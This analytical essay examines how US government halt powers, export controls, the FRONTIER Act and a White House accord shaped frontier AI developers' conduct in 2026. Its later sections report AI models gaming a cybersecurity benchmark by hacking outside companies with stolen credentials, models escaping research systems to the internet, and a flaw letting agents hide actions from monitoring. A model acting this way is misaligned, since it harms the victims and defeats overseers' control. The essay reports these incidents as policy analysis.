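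Anthropic's experience could have taught OpenAI a similar lesson. Weeks of testing and the advance notice before Fable 5's launch did not protect Anthropic from a halt, and officials attributed the order to how the company responded to their calls. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible. In terms of the contingency premise, the use of the power seemed to depend at least as much on the company's cooperation with officials as on the quality of its safeguards.

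The order against Anthropic had made the threat to other developers easier to believe, and in July Kessler made it explicit. Asked by a congressman whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

Fear could also make developers less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might become less transparent with the government about future models. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if disclosures can lead to enforcement. OpenAI did share information with the government in June, but it had started before the order, so its example is only weak evidence against this concern. Developers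 may also conclude from the Amazon report that officials will hear about a problem from a partner or competitor anyway, which would be a reason to report it first.

### Access decisions after June

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration would decide which organisations could use new frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that each partner in future limited releases would need explicit government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

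Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly decided for themselves who could use their most powerful cyber models, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, known as Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these decisions. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies alone decided their timing and scope.

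The denial may be correct as a description of the law, since the executive order gives officials no authority to refuse a release. It does not fit easily with what happened to GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI says it limited access because the government asked. Only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a licence in June, but in both companies' cases officials influenced who could use the model:

| Model | Government involvement before release | Who chose the first users | Delay or interruption |
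|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic coordinated with security agencies | Anthropic, but officials reportedly refused about 70 additions | Wider access came only after officials approved a list |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards and had notice of its release | Anthropic at launch; for Mythos 5 after 26 June, Commerce | Both models offline from 12 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July, and Mythos 5 in stages from late June |
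| GPT-5.6, June | Previews for about a month | OpenAI, with government approval | General release put back by weeks |

Anthropic also launched a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentions no government limit on Sonnet 5's users. Officials had said that models below Mythos's level did not pose the same risk, so the informal system may have covered only the most capable models.

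From August, it became harder to tell how much of this system remained. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, and CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports on AI models. When a developer releases a model in stages, outsiders cannot tell whether it is following the framework, complying with a private request or using its own safety policy.

Developers' later promises had causes besides the June order. CNA reports that under the voluntary accord with the White House, each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised internal controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. That problem is closer to the summer's hacking incidents than to the jailbreak that led to the order.

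### Safety and control of access

A change can give officials more control without making a model safer, and some changes do both.

| Change | Probable effect on safety | Effect on government control |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier for Fable 5 | Small, with a cost to people defending software | Little after the order ended |
| Earlier testing by government | Potentially large, if testers find flaws and developers fix them | Officials can object before release |
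| Reports of jailbreaks and malicious activity | Useful if officials act on them or warn others | Officials know more about misuse |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Some, from extra testing with few users | Officials could approve or reject customers |
| Government approval of partners for later releases | Mixed | Large |
| Right to restore controls on Anthropic | Indirect, if it makes Anthropic keep its promises | Large |

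The classifier is the most measurable safety change and probably one of the least valuable. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, an attacker it blocks could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's general work on jailbreaks is more promising. The company said it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are accurate. An agreed scale might help officials and developers settle disputes like the one they could not settle on 12 June.

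The GPT-5.6 preview gave OpenAI time for further testing before a general release. The company had already spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and human testers continued their attacks during the preview. Any problems found in those weeks would have affected about 20 companies instead of the general public. But OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release anyway, so the government improved safety only to the extent that the plan OpenAI accepted was stricter than its own.

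Officials may also choose partners better than a developer can, particularly if intelligence agencies know that a company has ties to a hostile government. The South Korean case would be an example if the suspicion was correct. However, a list of approved users that keeps out attackers can also keep out hospitals, banks and software firms that need to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Most of Mythos 5's approved users in late June were American, although foreign organisations use much of the same software. More than 100 security researchers had complained that the original ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

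Early testing could improve safety most, but its value depends on the testers. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre has too few people to examine a model properly, a developer that hands one over early gives the government a chance to delay the release and gets little safety testing in return.

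## What developers ask of government once a halt is possible

The industry still worried about the administration's arbitrary approach to vetting frontier models when Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, according to CIO Dive. A developer with that worry can change its models or try to change the government's power to restrict them.

A developer whose models could be halted can ask government for a binding rule that it can predict. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of a halt costing $500 million, whatever it does. Its expected loss is $50 million. Suppose also that a proposed law would require $25 million of audits and cut the chance of a halt to 2% for developers that pass them. The developer's expected cost under the law is $25 million for audits plus $10 million from a possible halt, or $35 million, so it should lobby for the law. If nobody could halt its models, it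 would oppose the same law.

A developer may also want rules that bind its rivals too. The June order hurt only Anthropic, whose customers hurried to competitors, whereas a rule that delays every developer hurts each of them less. Or the developer may offer a pledge hoping that legislators will lose interest in passing a statute, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. A firm with this aim should oppose a binding law, while a firm with either of the other aims should support one. Public statements are an imperfect guide to a firm's aims because a company can safely ask for a law it doesn't expect Congress to pass.

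### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. OpenAI was asking for federal rules again by 3 June 2026, when it published a policy agenda calling on Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026). A companion document, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposed building a national framework on the state laws and making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety.

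The order against Anthropic cannot explain these requests, because Commerce sent it nine days later. Other government action might explain them, since President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 the day before the requests and officials had already refused to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos Preview. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also notes that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week and that two House members released a draft AI bill. OpenAI may simply have wanted to influence a bill that was coming anyway.

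In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for compulsory tests. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the proposed evaluator could not block a deployment. Later that month, OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Both positions are consistent with OpenAI tolerating examination but wanting to decide for itself when to release a model.

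OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the situation demanded "more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, including common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted governments to agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who should have the power to order a stop.

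Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists compulsory alignment checks before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Lehane's post mentions such a check only as one OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, before wider use inside the company. A legal requirement to pass a test before release would be much closer to a halt power than anything Lehane asked for.

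OpenAI's September statement was only partly the reversal that NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls it, since OpenAI had already asked for compulsory federal evaluations in June. The clearer change was its support for four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. That support came only after all four had passed the legislature, and according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Governor Newsom signed two of them the same day.

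Six days later, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

Lehane attributed OpenAI's new view of the California bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Journalists pointed to the summer's hacking incidents, which had put OpenAI under pressure from the public and from Congress. Both explanations fit the timing better than the June order does. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and facing a class action over the Hugging Face hack, so it had commercial reasons to want a recognised safety standard it could tell investors and judges it had met. The threat of a halt may have added to these pressures, but OpenAI's positions alone can't show how much.

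### Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process. The predictability argument would lead one to expect this from a company that had just received a letter without an explanation. But Anthropic had favoured outside oversight of all frontier developers since at least February. The order gave the company a better reason to ask for limits on officials, in addition to the limits on developers it already supported.

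Anthropic later promised to help write a voluntary industry standard, which was much less ambitious than a statute. But the promise was part of the settlement with an administration that opposed new AI laws, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have chosen.

Meta's conduct fits the third aim best. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by binding law, and then in September 2026 it signed a White House accord that has no legal backing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Mark Zuckerberg calling the accord "a significant positive step". But a company that disliked binding rules for any other reason would have made the same choices.

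Google and xAI also signed the accord. Google had earlier accepted the whole EU code, while xAI had accepted only its safety chapter. Because the accord required so little, either company could have signed it with any of the three aims.

### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed law that would do most to replace discretion with rules began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. They introduced a much shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

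| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model before or at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit; register with Commerce |
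| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Pay a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, the licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two tasks to grading an essay, where it is quick to see that a student has answered the question but hard work to judge the argument.

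Section 8 of the bill would create a halt power, which differs from the one Commerce used in June:

| | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | National security | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage from certain causes |
| What it can stop | Access by foreign persons | Development, deployment or internal use |
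| Explanation | None of why the restrictions were necessary | The basis for the order and the conditions for ending it |
| Warning | Phone calls over about a day | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Challenge | Outside the usual procedure for challenging agencies | A fast hearing at which Commerce must justify the order, then federal court |

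The bill would broaden Commerce's power, since no existing federal instrument lets officials simply order an American developer to stop a training run. In exchange, developers would get reasons, deadlines and a hearing. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, so its support for audits does not mean it accepts this exchange.

Under the bill's rules, Anthropic could have made a stronger case against the June order. The bill counts a model's help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is not otherwise publicly available, and Anthropic mainly argued that other companies' models could do the same things. But Anthropic might have waited longer to be heard, because Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment and keep it in force for 45 days, while the June controls lasted 18 days.

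Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this wording, Commerce might still be able to send an export-control letter for another reason, such as the danger that a foreign military intelligence service will get the model. A developer that supported the bill to escape such letters could therefore still receive them.

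The bill gives more support to the contingency premise. A licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the developer to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A halt would then be more likely to follow from what an expert had found inside the company than from a competitor's phone call, and a developer could lower the risk of one by improving its safeguards. The weak point is that developers would choose and pay these organisations. King expects competition to reward rigour, because Commerce could revoke a careless organisation's licence. He also expects developers to avoid organisations known for being slow, and a thorough assessment may well be slow.

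### Pre-emption of state law

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A developer could therefore want a federal statute even if it did not fear a halt.

The first draft would have pre-empted state laws on the development of AI models. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy calling pre-emption a "non-starter". The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws this clause targets.

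OpenAI has consistently wanted a single national rule for frontier models, but it now accepts state rules until there is one. When it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. In June 2026 it supported all three of those state laws, but also wanted Congress to pre-empt state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. In September, Lehane encouraged states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national one, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

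The spread of state laws is therefore another possible explanation, besides the June order, for OpenAI's support for federal legislation. Pre-emption does not seem to be the only reason, though, because a company that only wanted light regulation would do better under California's SB 53 than under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's ordinary penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53's stop at $1 million per violation. The Act would also add an outside judgment of whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which SB 53 lacks.

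### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump posted the accord as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. News reports use both names.

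Each company promised four steps, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
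4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name an official auditor or a common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that some of the steps were existing practices or earlier promises.

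According to one sentence in the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The sentence on codification let all of them sign without agreeing on whether a law should follow.

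If the accord was a bargain, the companies gave up little. They choose their auditors, write their own standards and face no penalty. The government also gave up little, since the four steps bind only the companies and do not protect them from another export-control letter. Under Segerson and Miceli's model, such modest terms could mean that the companies bargained well or that a law was unlikely. There was good reason to think a law unlikely. Trump opposed federal legislation and said on the day of the signing that he would never "stifle" AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House plan for AI laws obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

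The model may also overestimate what the government wanted, because it assumes that the regulator values the law it could get by waiting. A regulator that thinks the law would do more harm than good has no reason to wait for it and will accept almost any agreement. Lyon described a similar case, a voluntary scheme from a government with no serious threat to make.

### The December milestones and the 535 legislators

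Officials tried to make the accord more definite that autumn. Trump had put the new Super Intelligence Force in charge of AI policy, and one of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. MeriTalk reports that he suggested having outside auditors report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He cited existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws as some of the tools for doing this.

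On 4 November, Emil Michael, another vice chair and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that within a week or two the task force would publish the laws that already applied to AI companies, to give Americans confidence in them (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Otherwise, he said, "535 legislators" (the full House and Senate) might write a regulation that "could kill the industry".

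This regulatory threat is unusual because the official making it also wanted to avoid the law. His warning gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but they can also infer from it that the administration, like them, opposes a statute.

Michael spoke the day after the midterm elections. With Trump opposed, the elections could make a statute much more likely only by changing his mind or by producing the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

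On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA gives these milestones:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
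| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, because it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The content of the promises is still vague. Companies may have an auditor a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and they only "aim" to meet the date for the board review. A company could reach every milestone with an undemanding standard and a friendly auditor. Published standards and the auditors' names and findings would show better than the dates whether the accord has changed anything.

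### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Critics close to the White House argue that large AI companies want regulation because it protects their position and raises costs for smaller competitors. Economists call a version of this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Stanciuc is also sceptical and writes that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind.

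The critics are right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of a $10 billion development budget and 1% of a $1 billion one. But the FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem, because its most expensive duties fall on very large developers and a company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties. OpenAI also asked for rules covering only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, and said the rules should not become a way to restrict open models.

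The bill's gaps would favour challengers too. King points out that a new company could spend well over $10 billion on research and still escape the top tier because it had little revenue. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power could escape the law completely, since officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. An incumbent trying to keep out newcomers would want to close both gaps.

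Capture could still happen later, when officials decide who may assess developers and what counts as adequate. The largest developers will have the most experience of these assessments and the most staff to send to meetings about them. If the standards come to resemble their existing procedures, a challenger that reaches the top tier will have to copy those procedures even if it has a cheaper way to be safe. The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the licensed organisations remain independent of the AI industry.

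The present system also favours large companies. In June, Altman and Amazon's chief executive could both speak directly to senior officials, but the head of a start-up with an equally capable model probably could not. For a small developer, a published rule with a hearing could be less of a burden than building that kind of access, even if larger companies helped write the rule.

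## Whether government power explains the training pauses of 2026

Stopping a training run is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than signing an accord, because it delays the next model and gives rivals time to catch up. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models, although no US official publicly ordered them to. If they did so because they feared a government halt, the pauses would be strong evidence that a power can change major decisions without being used. But both companies had also learned that their models had hacked other organisations, and they had employees, investors and possible lawsuits to consider.

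### The incidents and the pauses

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July also broke into four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

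Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July Anthropic announced its three break-ins, which it had found by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 5 August it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked a company during a test by a contractor, Irregular. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

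OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by restricting how it ran frontier models in its research clusters. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting that framework.

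Anthropic's delay came later and affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had also suspended general releases of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors.

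The table sets the main steps beside the government actions that were public at the time.

| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave | Government action already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters on work where they could execute code | Hugging Face breach | June order against Anthropic |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The breach; Astra's possible "Critical" rating | June order; EU halt power in force since 2 August |
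| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had reached the internet | EU information requests; Trump's promise that weekend not to "hinder or stifle" AI |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | As above; the White House accord followed a day later |
| November to at least January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it | FTC subpoenas; federal demand for incident reports; Justice Department task force on AI |
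| Announced 30 November | Anthropic introduced the 14-day wait | To slow models' role in improving their successors | As above |

### Seven explanations

Each possible motive implies something about when companies should pause, which of them should do so, and when they should start again.

| Motive | When pauses should start | Which companies should pause | When pauses should end |
|---|---|---|---|
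| The incidents themselves | Soon after staff find a serious fault | Those with serious incidents | When staff have fixed the fault |
| Liability and criminal exposure | When lawyers see a risk of claims or charges | Those whose models harmed outsiders | When the legal risk falls |
| Employees | After protests or resignations | Those that most need to keep worried researchers | When staff accept the safeguards |
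| Customers | After complaints or lost orders | Those that sell mainly to businesses | When buyers regain confidence |
| Share offerings | Before the shares go on sale | Those about to sell shares | Soon after the sale |
| Sincere concern | When leaders change their view of the risk, even without an incident | Those whose leaders worry most | When the risk falls, even if attention has already moved on |
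| Fear of government | After a threat, or when one seems likely | Any that officials can reach, especially those under investigation | When the threat fades |

Timing alone can't show very well whether a company paused out of concern about a breach or fear of officials, because a serious incident also makes government action more likely. Suppose an observer initially considers the two motives equally likely, and that a company would pause within days 80% of the time if it were concerned about the breach itself and 60% of the time if it feared officials. Seeing a pause within days would then raise the probability that the motive was concern about the breach only from 50% to about 57%. What a company stopped, and what it did before restarting, may be more informative.

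### Threats before and after the pauses

OpenAI's first known pause came about five weeks after the June order against Anthropic, but immediately after the breach. The order had made a halt easier to imagine, so it may have made OpenAI more cautious when the breach happened, but it does not seem to have been enough to prompt a pause before then.

OpenAI began its second training pause in September even though the president was publicly promising not to restrict AI. That weekend, Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force". *Trump says he'll create an AI task force* (Allyn, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said this was no concession to people worried about AI's dangers. However, MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes another part of the announcement, in which Trump promised to look for "BAD" using existing criminal and civil law. OpenAI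 had a particular reason to take that promise seriously. Later in September it disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though it said they had reached only public information.

The FTC's investigation makes the order of events harder to establish. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the probe began in the summer. The probe could end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It could have influenced all of OpenAI's pauses if the company heard about it in July, but none of them if the company heard only at the end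 of September.

The content of the pauses is better evidence that fear of a government halt didn't cause them. The June letter controlled foreigners' access to models, so a developer worried about another letter would mainly want to restrict a release or consult officials about customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. In August and September, OpenAI instead stopped training and running models inside the company. US officials had little power to intervene there, but that was where its models had been escaping. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act also covers risks that arise during development. Fear of a halt is a more plausible explanation for the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since officials had already shown that they could disrupt a release.

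Liability could also explain the internal pauses. A company whose model unexpectedly hacks someone can call it an accident, but that defence is much weaker if the company knows about the fault and another model does the same thing. This gave OpenAI a reason to stop quickly in September, whether it feared a private lawsuit or a prosecutor. But some of the most obvious legal threats came later. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and a memo on 13 October started the Justice Department's AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases. According to National Law Review (2026), the memo became public only on 5 November.

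### OpenAI and Anthropic compared with other developers

The FTC sent its first subpoenas in mid-October to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-documented pauses. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents about incidents and safeguards, and planned to send demands to other companies later. But the incidents probably led to both the FTC's interest and some of the pauses, so the investigation cannot be treated as an independent cause. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed.

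The federal government could have used the same powers on Google, Meta and xAI. KTVU's list includes OpenAI's halted rollout but no similar step at Google or Meta, and no incident at xAI. This is weak evidence that the three companies carried on as normal, because a news chronology can easily miss a private pause or a delayed release. If they did, a general fear of the federal government would not explain their conduct well. xAI's conduct, with no incident listed, would fit the view that companies pause because of incidents.

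Meta and Google are harder to explain on that view, since their models had also hacked outsiders. The incidents may have called for different fixes. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration during Irregular's test, and a company can correct a contractor's test without stopping its own training, while OpenAI's September escape happened in its own research systems. Google's slow disclosure also counts against the idea that companies become more open when officials might act. Google disclosed the hacks publicly four months after they happened, and only when a newspaper asked, though it may have told officials privately before then.

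### Employees, customers and investors

More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) pointed out that the industry could, in theory, stop the work itself. The pauses that followed were much narrower than an industry-wide slowdown, but employees probably influenced at least one decision. KTVU attributes the halt in GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

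OpenAI did not always defer to its safety staff. In October it dismissed three employees, two of whom believed the company had punished them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the employees had broken rules on sensitive information, and it disputed their account (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

Customers are the least convincing explanation. Neither company named them as a reason. Most buyers cannot tell whether a developer has paused an internal training run, though they do notice when its next product is late.

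The share offering may explain when Anthropic announced its delay, but probably not why it delayed. The company had filed confidentially for an offering by early June, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. It listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. If Anthropic had wanted to impress investors with its caution, it would have announced the delay before selling the shares. Waiting makes more sense if it was afraid of putting them off. When it announced the delay, the shares had already fallen below their $83 offering price, so further bad news for growth was unwelcome.

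### What ended the pauses

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, the day after the FTC confirmed its investigation. If OpenAI had paused only to escape attention, it would have restarted in a quieter week, although it did not announce the restart until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it fixed what they found before restarting. These tests and fixes are roughly what one would expect if the escape itself had caused the pause.

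Two other events that week could support the view that OpenAI feared the government, because they may have lowered the risk of a halt just before OpenAI restarted. At the accord's signing on 29 September, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The next day Jay Clayton, soon to lead the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a pause in AI development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Outsiders also had limited means of checking OpenAI's repairs. In a separate review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

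Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincere concern, because the company denied that any incident had prompted it and seems to have accepted a real competitive setback. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic did continue smaller experiments, which recovered some of the lost time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

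Amodei had recommended waiting 60–90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it when no new incident is in the news would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern than the announcement was.

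Amodei's essay also asked for more government power. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models whose safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities. A company that had paused mainly to avoid a government power to halt training would have little reason to request a stronger one, unless it expected that power to restrict its rivals more. Anthropic may have hoped that a costly delay would strengthen its case for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) warns that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

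### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers needed to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up with capabilities. In September, he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges came more than two weeks before the White House accord asked companies to use an external auditor or evaluator, so the idea did not come from the accord.

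Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge by 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

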